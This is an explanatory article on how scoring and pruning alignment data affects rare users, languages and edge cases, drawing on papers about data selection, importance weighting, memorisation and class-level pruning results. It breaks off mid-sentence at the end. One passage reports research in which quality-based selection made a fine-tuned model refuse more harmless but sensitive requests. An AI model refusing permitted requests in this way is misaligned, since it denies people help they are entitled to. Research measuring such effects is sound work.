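# How selecting alignment data by usefulness affects rare users and edge cases

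## What is utility-based selection of alignment data, and who counts as rare?

Developers train a large language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous corpus, mostly web pages. Developers then train it on a much smaller collection of examples that shape its behaviour, called alignment data. Some are demonstrations, which pair a request with a good response to imitate. Preference pairs hold two responses to one request, with a label for the better one. Safety examples show when to refuse and when to help. Reinforcement-learning prompts have no answer to copy, so the model writes its own responses and a grader scores them. For Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists about 2.1 million demonstrations and 150,000 preference pairs across chat, mathematics, coding and other categories.

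Developers often don't train on everything they collect. They give each example a utility score, which estimates how much it helps a chosen goal, and then keep the high-scoring examples or give them more weight. The goal is usually average performance over many test questions. That average can rise even when the model gets worse at handling rare cases, which are people and situations that make up a small share of the data. Examples include speakers of a minority language, someone with an unusual request, and a kind of harm that few safety examples cover.

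### Pruning is reweighting with zeros

*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) divides every selection method into two parts. A utility function gives each example a number, and a selection mechanism uses that number to decide what to do with the example, such as keeping it if it scores above 0.9 or repeating it three times.

Dropping an example and repeating it look like different acts, but they change training in the same way. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower a loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the desired response. Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, write the loss under selection as a weighted sum over all N examples in the pool:

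L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ), with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ wᵢ = 1

Here ℓ is the loss on one request xᵢ and its response yᵢ. Ordinary training sets every weight to 1/N. Pruning gives removed examples a weight of zero and divides the total weight equally among the remaining examples. Reweighting allows any weights that add up to one, so *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) treats selection as a special case of it.

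The same weights also describe which population the model learns from. If p is the distribution of the pool, the training distribution is

q(xᵢ, yᵢ) = p(xᵢ, yᵢ) × N wᵢ

When a developer keeps a tenth of the pool, each kept example's share of the data grows tenfold and each rejected example's share falls to zero. The model then fits the distribution of the selected data, q, instead of the distribution of the original pool, p.

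This can have unintended consequences. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on subsets of about 300,000 demonstrations, with a selection budget (the fraction of the pool that is kept) of 10% of tokens. Refusal phrases were 1.47 times as common in the data selected by a quality score as in the pool. The model trained on that data refused 14.4% of harmless but sensitive requests, compared with 9.6% for a model trained on a random selection of the same size. Selecting by quality score also improved task results, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the increase in refusals.

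### How developers score examples

Difficulty scores come from image classification. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted "forgetting events" for each training image. A forgetting event occurs when the network misclassifies an image that it classified correctly the last time the image came up. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, 31.3% of the training images were never forgotten in any of five runs once the network had learned them, so these are the images to prune.

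Forgetting counts require a long training run before any pruning can start. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, proposed two scores that work within a few passes over the data:

GraNd(x, y) = E ‖∇ℓ(x, y; θ)‖₂

EL2N(x, y) = E ‖p(x; θ) − y‖₂

GraNd is the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly an example affects the parameters during training. EL2N is the length of the error vector p − y, where p contains the predicted class probabilities and y has a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. With three classes, the first of which is correct, a prediction of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) scores about 0.12 and a prediction of (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) scores about 1.07. Both GraNd and EL2N are averaged over several training runs. Training on only the half of CIFAR-10 with the highest EL2N scores slightly improved test accuracy. The original paper also reported that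 GraNd worked before any training, but Kirsch (2023), in *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?*, traced that result to a software bug, and the paper's corrected version withdraws it. For language models, developers use similar measures, such as the loss on a response or, for reasoning problems, the model's pass rate.

Influence scores estimate how training on one example would change performance on a target set, so unlike difficulty, they depend on what the developer wants the model to be good at. The best-known influence method for instruction data is *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), which has four steps.

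1. Train a small add-on to the model briefly, on a random 5% of the pool, and save a checkpoint after each pass.
2. At each checkpoint, compute the parameter update that every candidate example would cause, and compress it to 8,192 numbers.
3. Compute the gradients of a few target examples, compare them with the stored updates, and keep the top 5% of candidates.
4. Train the final model on those.

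The comparison in the third step is

Inf(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ cos(∇ℓ(z′; θᵢ), Γ(z; θᵢ))

where z is a candidate, z′ a target example, Γ the candidate's update, and ηᵢ the average learning rate in pass i. A cosine near one means that training on z moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on z′. When the target set has several parts, a candidate's score is its maximum over them. One of the test sets, TydiQA, covers nine languages, and the target set held a single example of each. That is generous to a small language that appears in the target set, since one good match is enough. A language missing from the target set gets no such help.

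A simpler approach is to ask another model for a grade. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of every response in Alpaca, a set of 52,002 machine-written demonstrations, from 0 to 5. The rule was

S = {x in V : G(x) ≥ 4.5}

with V the full set and G the grade. It kept 9,229 examples, or 17.75%. Developers also use reward models for grading. These are models trained on human comparisons to score responses.

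Preference pairs offer a further quantity, the margin between their two responses. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, computed it from a model that had already been through preference training, π, and the same model before that training, π_ref:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Δr = r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)

The constant β sets the scale of the gap, Δr. A large Δr means the scoring model already scores the chosen response well above the rejected one, so training on the pair would add little. The method keeps the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. Reward models trained on those pairs had higher overall accuracy than models trained on a random 10% on all four datasets, and higher than models trained on the full set on one. Because the ranking uses signed values, pairs where the scoring model gives the rejected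 response a higher score are selected first. Some of these will be labelling mistakes and others sincere minority preferences, and the gap alone can't distinguish them.

Data Shapley is the most principled score and by far the most expensive. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, borrowed it from a rule in game theory for dividing the winnings of a team. For n examples in a dataset D, the value of example i is

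φᵢ = C Σ_S [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / (n−1 choose |S|)

where V(S) is the performance of a model trained on subset S, the sum runs over every subset of D without i, and C is a constant. In words, it averages how much the example adds to every possible dataset it could join. Up to that constant, no other formula meets three conditions: an example that never changes performance is worth zero, two examples that always contribute equally are worth the same, and when the performance measure is a sum of several measures, so is the value. Exact calculation means training a model on every subset. The practical version shuffles the data, adds examples one at a time, records each change in performance, and repeats. Ghorbani and Zou used the results both ways, removing examples with negative values and using the remaining values as weights in the loss.

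### Why select at all?

One reason to select data is to save money. Chen and colleagues estimate that their filter cut the cost of training a 7-billion-parameter model from $27.31 to $4.78. These sums are small, but the proportional saving carries over to bigger runs.

The stronger reason is that selection often makes the model better, since alignment data contain wrong answers, duplicates and bad labels. *ZGCM-1* (2026), the technical report of an open model for mathematics and search, reports that removing about half of the candidate demonstrations improved aggregate results, though some individual benchmarks got worse. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) has a cleaner comparison between two runs that used 512,000 examples from the same pool and differed only in how the developers chose them. Choosing examples to address the model's own errors in mathematics and code raised the average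 score across eleven benchmarks by 1.5 points. Alignment pools are also small compared with pretraining corpora, which, as *AIR* (2025) points out, makes slow, resource-intensive scoring practical.

Some pipelines remove much less data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes filtering phases that each removed 0–1% of most of its reasoning data. Findings from 5% or 10% budgets don't necessarily apply to such a pipeline.

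### Correcting a sample, or chasing a measure

Statisticians were reweighting data long before anyone scored examples for usefulness, and for a different purpose. Classical importance weighting starts from a population that the analyst can name. As Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, set it out, following work by Shimodaira in 2000, the weight of an example is

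w(x) = p_target(x) / p_data(x)

If speakers of some dialect send 4% of requests but supply 1% of the data, each of their examples gets a weight of 4 and everyone else's gets about 0.97. The expected weighted loss then equals the expected loss over the target population. This holds provided that the right response to a given request is the same in both populations, and that everyone in the target population appears in the data at all. A weight cannot revive a group with no examples. (Whether large neural networks still respect such weights after long training is a separate problem.)

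The algebra matches the N wᵢ of utility selection, and the term "importance" is used in both fields, so the two are easy to confuse. They differ in where the ratio comes from. Utility selection gives weight to whatever improves the chosen measure, and nobody has to specify which population the result represents. Xu and colleagues define an example as "high-quality" if spending budget on it improves the target objective for the current model at its current point in training.

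Utility-based selection and importance weighting can treat the same data differently, as a medical example from Ghorbani and Zou shows. They estimated the value of patient data from 22 British health centres for predicting colon cancer, and the value of Nottingham's data was clearly negative. They suspected this was because Nottingham's patients differed from the general population. Age was the strongest predictor overall, but it did not significantly separate diagnosed from healthy people there. A developer selecting by utility would drop Nottingham's data, while one using importance weights to represent Britain would keep it at its share of the population, because its patients are among the people the model is meant to describe.

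Developers could choose a measure that protects small groups, such as performance on whichever group does worst, but few methods use one. Xu and colleagues list nine methods for alignment data. Four of them, including LESS, optimize for an average, and one optimizes for the worst-off group, though it groups data by task rather than by kind of person.

### Three kinds of rarity

Rare users are people whose language, dialect or background appears in few examples. Unusual requests are uncommon tasks, formats or combinations of constraints, whoever makes them. Rare harms are kinds of danger that safety examples seldom cover. These categories overlap only partly. A speaker of a small language mostly asks for ordinary things, such as a recipe or help with a letter, while a native English speaker may want a sonnet without the letter E. Adding examples in more languages doesn't help with requests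 like the sonnet. All three categories belong to the long tail of cases that are individually rare but together make up a sizeable part of use.

"Rare" can also mean rare in the data or rare in use, and neither necessarily means hard for the model. Programming is a common use of AI, but keyword searches by Chen and colleagues found only 718 coding examples in Alpaca, or 1.4%. The alignment data for Olmo 3 include 186,345 demonstrations in one Python dataset alone, nearly 9% of the total.

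Hard examples may simply contain errors. When Toneva and colleagues gave random labels to 20% of CIFAR-10, those images became the most forgotten, even though they were too numerous to be rare. With the original labels, the most forgotten images tended to have uncommon features, such as a brown background behind a truck. A difficulty score therefore doesn't separate errors from unusual examples, and pruning experiments have measured the effects on whole classes. A rare example can also be easy if the model already learned what it needs in pretraining.

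### Telling the budget from the score

A selector might keep 10% of a pool of 100,000 examples, of which 1,000 are in one language. Random selection would keep about 100 of those 1,000. If the selector keeps 40, the group's retention rate, the fraction of its examples that the selector keeps, is 4%. The group's share of the data falls from 1% to 0.4%, so its enrichment ratio, the share after selection divided by the share before, is 0.4.

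The language has lost 960 examples. The budget alone accounts for 900 of them, since any method that treats everyone alike would remove about that many. The score accounts for the other 60, more than half of the 100 or so that the language would otherwise have kept. Chance is unlikely to explain that loss, because random draws would typically keep within ten or so of 100. With smaller groups, the budget alone can remove every example. If a language has ten examples, a random 10% selection leaves none of them about a third of the time.

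The table applies the same arithmetic to published figures for the coding examples in AlpaGasus and for two sources of safety preference pairs from *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026). The latter paper kept only pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected response.

| Group | In the pool | Expected at random | Actually kept | Retention rate | Enrichment ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
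| One language (worked example) | 1,000 of 100,000 | 100 | 40 | 4.0% | 0.40 |
| Coding, AlpaGasus | 718 of 52,002 | 127 | 85 | 11.8% | 0.67 |
| HH-RLHF safety pairs | 49,388 of 92,840 | 5,815 | 3,969 | 8.0% | 0.68 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF safety pairs | 43,452 of 92,840 | 5,116 | 6,962 | 16.0% | 1.36 |

Coding and HH-RLHF have almost the same enrichment ratio, but for different reasons. In HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected responses were safe, so most pairs lacked the contrast the filter selects for. Chen and colleagues found that the model trained on filtered data did no better at coding than the model trained on all 52,002 examples, and they attributed this to the heavy filtering of coding data. But their comparison doesn't separate the effect of using fewer examples from the effect of selecting them by score.

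To isolate the effect of the score, Chen and colleagues also trained a random baseline, a model trained on a random subset of the same size. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 12.20% and the random baseline 11.59%, a difference of one problem, even though a random subset would have contained about 1.5 times as many coding examples. An enrichment ratio below 1 is a reason to test the model on the affected group, but it doesn't establish that the model now serves that group worse.

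## Why would a score that helps the average discard rare examples?

In the worked example above, selecting by score left one language with about 60 fewer examples than the 100 that random selection would have kept. Good examples can be discarded this way for four reasons. The target set may leave the group out, a cutoff may magnify the effect of a small gap in scores, rare examples may look like mistakes, and the selection method may not account for the examples already chosen. Each reason depends on assumptions, and when they don't hold, the same kind of score can favour rare examples.

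### Target sets with gaps

*Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that two methods similar to LESS also need a target set. If the target set contains no Welsh, a Welsh example gets no credit for improving the model's Welsh. Its score depends only on whether it helps with the requests in the set.

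Small target sets easily miss small groups. If a group sends a fraction p of all requests and a developer draws m of them at random, the chance of missing the group altogether is (1 − p)ᵐ. For a group that sends 1% of requests, 50 draws miss it about 60% of the time. The developer needs about 300 draws to bring that chance below 5%.

The omission does less damage when a group's examples are also useful to everyone else. A mathematics problem in Welsh may teach as much arithmetic as one in English, and if so it scores well anyway. Selection can also improve a rare skill if the developer includes that skill in the target set. Dai and colleagues used LESS to select from a pool of coding, mathematics and logic demonstrations that was built to teach reasoning. Their target set also covered general knowledge and following precise instructions. On the instruction-following test, an 8-billion-parameter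 Llama model scored 17.5 after training on the whole pool, 18.8 after training on a random 15%, and 21.2 after training on the 15% that LESS selected.

### A small gap and a hard cutoff

Suppose that scores in two groups follow normal curves with the same spread, that the small group's mean is half a standard deviation lower, and that the selector keeps the top 10%. The small group is too small to move the cutoff much, so the cutoff sits 1.28 standard deviations above the large group's mean. That is 1.78 above the small group's mean, and

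P(Z > 1.78) ≈ 0.037

where Z is a standard normal variable. The small group's retention rate is therefore about 3.7%, and its enrichment ratio is about 0.37. The underlying gap is modest, since the average example from the small group still outscores 31% of the large group. But the cutoff acts on the top end of the curves, where a small shift makes a large proportional difference.

With the same gap, the enrichment ratio falls from 0.87 when the selector keeps 90% of the pool to 0.62 when it keeps half and 0.24 when it keeps 1%.

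Many pipelines filter more than once. If a second pass also keeps 10%, has the same gap and scores examples independently of the first, the ratio falls to 0.37 × 0.37, or about 0.14. Of 1,000 rare examples in a pool of 100,000, about 37 survive the first pass and one or two survive the second, whereas random selection would have left ten. Two passes that rank examples identically remove fewer rare examples, because together they amount to a single 1% cut, for which the ratio is 0.24.

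The gap in scores can have causes other than usefulness. Dai and colleagues found that LESS's influence scores differ in scale between tasks, sometimes by orders of magnitude. Scores for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were much higher than those for BIG-Bench Hard, a test of logical reasoning, even though the pool was more relevant to reasoning. LESS compares the raw scores, so it filled much of its 10% budget with examples that scored highest for MMLU. The resulting model scored 62.0 on BIG-Bench Hard, against 65.0 for the random baseline, and did no better than the baseline on MMLU, with 64.7 against 64.9.

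A wider spread of scores can offset a lower mean. If the small group's scores vary 1.4 times as much as the large group's, about 10% of its examples clear the cutoff even though its mean is half a point lower. A score that favours difficulty may also raise the small group's mean above the large group's. If its mean is half a standard deviation higher, the small group keeps about 22% of its examples, more than twice its proportional share.

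### Rare examples that look like mistakes

Rare examples and mislabelled ones both tend to have a high loss, so a developer who removes high-loss examples to clean up the data can remove rare examples along with the mislabelled ones. Similarly, networks trained on CIFAR-10 often learned to classify both kinds correctly and later got them wrong again.

Even a filter that removes little data can discard every example from a rare group. Suppose a pool of 100,000 examples includes 2,000 with wrong labels and 1,000 from a rare group, and these 3,000 have the highest losses. Dropping the 3% with the highest losses removes every mislabeled example and the entire rare group. Keeping only that 3% preserves the rare group, but two thirds of the labels in the resulting training set are wrong.

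Some methods can distinguish mislabelled examples from rare ones. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) trained a network on half of the data until it fitted every example, then continued training on the other half and recorded when it started getting each of the original examples wrong. The networks forgot mislabelled examples quickly and rare ones slowly. On CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels, ranking examples by forgetting time put a mislabelled image ahead of a correctly labelled one 94% of the time. Scores based on the first round of training did so 58% to 90% of the time. The method also worked on film reviews, where the ten sentences that the paper lists as quickly forgotten by a BERT model all had wrong labels.

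Mistakes inside a rare group are harder to handle. In their synthetic data, Maini and colleagues mislabelled only examples from common groups, where many other examples contradict the wrong label. If a group has only one example and its label is wrong, no other example contradicts it. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorisation, describes a check that could help in principle. Useful and useless rare examples both strongly affect the model's prediction for the example itself, but only the useful ones also improve its prediction for at least one test example. This check requires test examples from the rare group, which an incomplete target set lacks.

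### Scoring each example on its own

A model learns less from the ten-thousandth recipe request than from the tenth. LESS scores each example without regard to those already selected, so its scores don't reflect this decline.

Suppose every common example scores 0.90 and every rare one scores 0.80. A selector that picks the highest scores first takes all the common examples before any rare one. But if each common example is actually worth 10% less than the one before, the first three are worth 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73, so the best third choice is a rare example, worth 0.80.

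Dai and colleagues built a selector, BIDS, that takes account of this. It first rescales the influence scores so that every target example has the same mean and spread, which deals with the problem of units. It then picks examples one at a time, choosing the candidate i with the highest value of

Δ(i) = maxⱼ [Aᵢⱼ − (1/|T|) Σₖ Aₖⱼ]

where Aᵢⱼ is the influence of candidate i on target example j, and the sum runs over the examples k already in the selected set T. A candidate scores well if it helps some target much more than the current selection does. With a 10% budget, BIDS averaged 46.0 over seven tests, compared with 44.4 for LESS and 44.9 for the random baseline. These tests cover kinds of task, so the result says nothing directly about kinds of user.

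Diminishing returns are also an assumption. For very small groups, each added example can at first help more than the one before. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) pretrained models on web text mixed with invented biographies, then tested them on facts about the people described. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up between 10% and 25% of the data, and recall began to rise steadily only above 30%. More training barely helped. With biographies at 20% of the data, the model still recalled almost none of them after training on each one about 3,000 times.

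Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A small model lowers its overall loss most by using its capacity on web text, until the biographies become common enough to be worth storing. Randomly removing some of the biographies made each remaining one appear more often, and the model then learned more of them in total. So pruning *within* a rare group can sometimes help it, at least with facts in pretraining. The same thresholds may not hold for alignment data, where the model often needs to learn a way of behaving instead of thousands of separate facts.

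### The mix that minimises average error

All four problems come from measuring usefulness badly. A developer who measured it perfectly but cared only about average error might still neglect small groups.

Suppose that group g makes up a fraction p_g of use, and that its error falls with its number of training examples n_g as A n_g^(−b). The constant b sets how fast the group learns. If the developer has N examples in total and gives each group a share q_g, the average error is

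E = Σ_g p_g A (q_g N)^(−b)

The shares must add up to one. At the minimum, moving an example from one group to another can't reduce the average, so the marginal benefit is the same number λ for every group:

b A N^(−b) p_g q_g^(−(1+b)) = λ

Solving for q_g gives

q_g = p_g^(1/(1+b)) / Σ_h p_h^(1/(1+b))

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues derived a slightly more general form of this rule in *Representation Matters* (2021). Because the exponent 1/(1+b) is below one, the groups' shares of the data are more equal than their shares of the population. With population shares of 99% and 1% and b = 0.5, the two terms are 0.99^(2/3) ≈ 0.993 and 0.01^(2/3) ≈ 0.046. The small group should get 0.046/1.040, or about 4.5% of the data, compared with its 1% of use.

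Each new example makes a big difference to the small group because it has so few, and this can outweigh the group's small weight in the average. If both groups start with data in proportion to their use, one more example from the small group lowers *average* error about ten times as much as one more from the large group.

The table applies the formula to this case with the total amount of data fixed. All changes are relative to a proportional split, and the top two rows use the enrichment ratios from the cutoff example.

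| Small group's share of the data | Small group's error | Large group's error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14% (after two cutoffs) | +167% | −0.4% | +15% |
| 0.37% (after one cutoff) | +64% | −0.3% | +5.5% |
| 1% (proportional) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4.5% (lowest average error) | −53% | +1.8% | −3.2% |
| 10% | −68% | +4.9% | −1.8% |
| 50% | −86% | +41% | +29% |

Under these assumptions, giving the small group too little data is a mistake even for a developer who cares only about the average. The mistake is easy to miss because any share from 1% to about 14% gives an average at least as good as the proportional split, while the small group's error varies by more than a factor of three. Rolf and colleagues saw the same pattern when they varied the mix of two groups in five real datasets, including skin-lesion photographs, book reviews and census records. Average performance stayed fairly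 flat across the middle of the range, but each group's performance could change considerably.

*Shift is Good* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same rule using the example of an exam that is 90% European history and 10% Chinese history. If the error in each subject is inversely proportional to the time spent studying it, a student should spend 75% of the time on European history and 25% on Chinese history. This cuts the expected error by a fifth compared with a 90/10 split.

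They also tested the idea on a small language model with about 50 million parameters. The model had to apply a chain of simple functions to a digit. There were 100,000 functions, some far more common than others. Replacing 30% of the training data with examples that used every function equally often made learning about 2.5 times as efficient, even though the test kept the original frequencies. The task is artificial, but the model did better on average because rare skills got more than their natural share of the training data.

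### Unequal groups and transfer

The derivation assumes that both groups have the same learning curve. If the small group is easier to learn, so that its error is lower by a constant factor for any given number of examples, it needs less data. But that factor has to be large to change the conclusion. In the 99-to-1 example, the small group's best share would fall to 1% only if its error were about a tenth of the large group's at the same number of examples.

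Differences in learning speed matter more. Medvedev and colleagues show that if the small group's error falls faster than the large group's, the small group's best share of the data shrinks towards zero as the total grows, although the number of its examples keeps rising. If its error falls more slowly, its best share eventually approaches all of the data. Real groups seem to learn at different speeds. When Rolf and colleagues fitted separate curves to census data, the exponent was 0.018 for women and 0.21 for men, though they warn that such estimates are imprecise.

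The best training mix can also depend on how much data is available. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (2026) analyses a single model that learns an easier and a harder domain. With unlimited data, the best mix matches the target mix, however hard the second domain is. When examples are scarce, as they usually are for a rare group in alignment data, extra data from the harder domain can help.

The other big assumption is that groups learn only from their own examples. Rolf and colleagues relax it by writing a group's error as

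σ_g² n_g^(−b) + τ_g² n^(−c) + δ_g

The first term depends on the group's own examples. The second shrinks as the total number of examples, n, grows, whoever they come from, and the third is error that no amount of data removes. Since n stays the same however the developer divides the data, the second term doesn't affect the best split. Transfer of this kind therefore lowers everyone's error but leaves the 4.5% unchanged. A group that benefits mostly from shared data also loses less when the selector neglects it.

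Transfer between particular groups is less predictable and can help or hurt. *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies regression problems in which two domains follow the same underlying rule but have different inputs. For some combinations of inputs and dataset sizes, error on the target domain falls at a faster *rate* with both datasets than with either alone. A small group in that position benefits greatly from other people's data.

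Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, found that adding one type of instruction data can raise or lower accuracy on another. They generated eight types of question from neuroscience papers and fine-tuned models on different mixtures of 6,000 examples each. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, including definitions in place of an average question type raised accuracy on questions that combine several facts by 5.3 percentage points. Adding those combined questions to a mixture lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points. Including critiques of research methods in place of an average type lowered accuracy on the combined questions by 9.7 points.

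If a large group's examples interfere with a small group in this way, the small group needs fewer of the large group's examples, which counting the small group's own examples won't reveal. Rolf and colleagues had one such case in their skin-lesion data, where the largest source supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all 7,401 were benign. Removing that source improved performance on the other sources from 0.890 to 0.905, on a scale where 1 is perfect ranking. A small group's examples can also interfere with a large group, and then dropping them raises the average. No general rule about each group's share of the data settles such cases, so a developer has to measure how training on one group's examples affects performance on the other.

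### Examples that appear only once

We can learn little from smooth learning curves about a group with only one or two examples. The main theory for such groups comes from *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019), which asks why the best image classifiers fit nearly all of their training data, including unusual and mislabeled examples.

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as birds of a certain species seen from a certain angle. A few are common and a great many are rare, so a dataset of n examples contains many "singletons", each the only example from its subpopulation. Some singletons come from subpopulations with a frequency of around 1/n, which together make up a sizeable part of future cases, so learning these singletons improves accuracy. Others come from subpopulations so rare that they will hardly ever turn up again, and learning them makes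 almost no difference. A learner can't distinguish the two kinds from a single example, so the best strategy is to learn them all.

This requires memorisation, which Feldman defines as the gap between two probabilities:

mem(i) = P(correct on i | trained with i) − P(correct on i | trained without i)

An example has a high value if the model gets it right only because it was in the training data. The main theorem then puts a price on getting singletons wrong:

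expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons that the model gets wrong)

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

Here α is the frequency of a subpopulation, and the fraction is the average frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once in n draws. Feldman considers a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are singletons, and each one that the model gets wrong adds about 0.47/n to its expected error. The lowest possible error is about 15% with ten balanced classes, and a learner that fits the singletons poorly ends up about 7 percentage points above the lowest possible error.

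The theorem covers any learning procedure, including pruning followed by training. If a selector drops a singleton and nothing else in the data reveals the answer, the model will probably get that case wrong. A random 10% subset drops nine out of ten singletons, and a filter that removes high-loss examples is likely to drop even more.

Even when labels can be wrong, fitting a singleton is still the best choice if its label is more likely to be right than any alternative, though the expected benefit shrinks as the label becomes less trustworthy. In a subpopulation with many examples, the other examples reveal the right answer, and fitting a mislabeled one can do harm.

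As evidence, Feldman points to training methods that protect privacy by strictly limiting what a model can learn from any one example. One such method reached 82.7% accuracy on photographs of house numbers, versus 92.8% without the protection. These methods also restrict training in other ways, so failing to learn from rare examples may explain only part of that gap.

Later work has mostly extended the theory. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes an information-theoretic proof that near-optimal accuracy requires memorising singletons. It also cautions that memorising can hurt when many labels are wrong, and that the theoretical settings may not resemble typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorisation helps more than Feldman claimed, because a model can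 combine rare things it has memorised to handle new cases.

Medvedev and colleagues get a different answer when the learner sees few training examples. In one of their models, the learner knows nothing about a fact until it sees it once, and then knows it perfectly. The training mix that minimises average error can leave out the rarest facts entirely. For example, if three facts come up 50%, 40% and 10% of the time and only two training examples can be drawn, the best sampling probabilities are about 56%, 44% and zero.

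Medvedev and colleagues disagree with Feldman because they assume the learner is given the frequency of each fact, so it can safely skip the ones that hardly matter. Feldman's learner has to estimate those frequencies from the training data. Developers of language models are usually closer to the situation Feldman describes, since one odd request in an alignment dataset might represent thousands of users or nobody else.

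Pretrained models have one advantage over Feldman's learner, which can't work out a singleton's label from the rest of its data. If a model already learned from pretraining how to answer a rare request, an example of that request has a memorisation value close to zero, and dropping it does very little harm.

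## What happened to the weakest classes and groups in data-pruning experiments?

Image classification is the easiest place to test whether selecting data by scores that raise average accuracy hurts the weakest groups, so almost all the controlled evidence comes from there. Every image has a class label, so researchers can count how many examples are removed from each class, retrain the network on the rest, and measure its accuracy on each class. The standard datasets have classes of equal size, so the weakest class is usually weak because its images are hard to classify, not because they are rare.

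### High averages and missing classes

*DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) compared five selection methods with random pruning on four sets of photographs: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet. The methods were EL2N, GraNd, forgetting counts, Dynamic Uncertainty, and CoreSet, which picks images that together cover the network's internal representation of the data. The paper reported both average accuracy and worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the class the network classifies least well. Each result is an average over three random seeds.

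Dynamic Uncertainty favours images for which the probability the network assigns to the correct class fluctuates most during training. It arguably had the best average accuracy of all the methods on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but its worst-class accuracy was very poor. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images in each of its 100 classes, so keeping a random 10% would leave about 50 per class, but Dynamic Uncertainty left some classes with none.

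Average accuracy can easily hide a large drop in one class. If a network classifies 36% of a class's images correctly and pruning then removes all the training images for that class, its accuracy there falls to zero, but the average over 100 classes falls by only 0.36 points. At small budgets, Dynamic Uncertainty removed the most images from the classes that a network trained on the full dataset already classified worst. This may be because the predicted probability of the correct class barely changes during training for images that the network learns immediately or never learns, so the method discards both.

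Pruning by GraNd or forgetting counts did less harm. The table gives average accuracy, then worst-class accuracy, in per cent. Networks trained on the full CIFAR-100 dataset had an average accuracy of 70.0% and a worst-class accuracy of 35.8%. For TinyImageNet, the figures were 61.6% and 17.8%.

| Dataset and share kept | Random baseline | GraNd | Forgetting counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 80% | 68.2 / 33.0 | 69.3 / 39.0 | 69.4 / 33.3 |
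| CIFAR-100, 50% | 64.8 / 30.1 | 58.5 / 31.7 | 65.2 / 34.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 30% | 59.1 / 24.7 | 40.4 / 12.3 | 56.1 / 26.3 |
| TinyImageNet, 80% | 59.7 / 17.3 | 60.0 / 15.8 | 60.2 / 15.2 |
| TinyImageNet, 50% | 53.6 / 10.0 | 48.7 / 12.4 | 48.1 / 9.5 |
| TinyImageNet, 30% | 47.8 / 8.7 | 30.4 / 1.0 | 25.9 / 1.0 |

Pruning almost always lowered accuracy on the weakest class compared with training on the full dataset, and Vysogorets and colleagues conclude that current methods often widen the gaps between classes. But much of that loss comes from training on fewer examples. Randomly removing half of CIFAR-100 cut worst-class accuracy from 35.8% to 30.1%, and removing the same amount using GraNd scores or forgetting counts gave slightly better results. Across CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, these two methods beat random pruning on the weakest class in 12 of 18 comparisons.

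Pruning with these two scores did the clearest damage at a 30% budget, especially on TinyImageNet, where accuracy on the weakest class fell to 1%. Average accuracy also collapsed at that budget, so a developer would probably notice the problem. Dynamic Uncertainty is more worrying because average accuracy stayed high.

Small differences in the table mean little. The experiments set aside half of the test images for validation, which leaves about 50 per class on CIFAR-100, so a single image changes a class's accuracy by about two percentage points in any one run.

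Light pruning can help weak classes. According to Vysogorets and colleagues, *Classification Bias on a Data Diet* (Pote, Adnan and colleagues, 2023) found that classes with poor accuracy did better when the network trained on the 80–90% of the data that EL2N kept than when it trained on all of it. GraNd's result with 80% of CIFAR-100 fits this finding, but its result with 80% of TinyImageNet doesn't. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) tested three scores, including EL2N, by using each to remove 20% of ImageNet. The hardest classes lost slightly more accuracy than the easier ones. When around 80% of the data is kept, the effect on weak classes seems to be small and can be positive or negative.

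### Why extra hard examples may not help

Most of these scores remove more images from easy classes than from hard ones, which ought to help the hard classes. Vysogorets and colleagues use a toy example to show why it may not. Two classes are equally common, and each example is a single number. The easy class follows a normal curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5. The hard class has mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The classifier chooses a cutoff t and assigns everything above it to the hard class, so the error rates are

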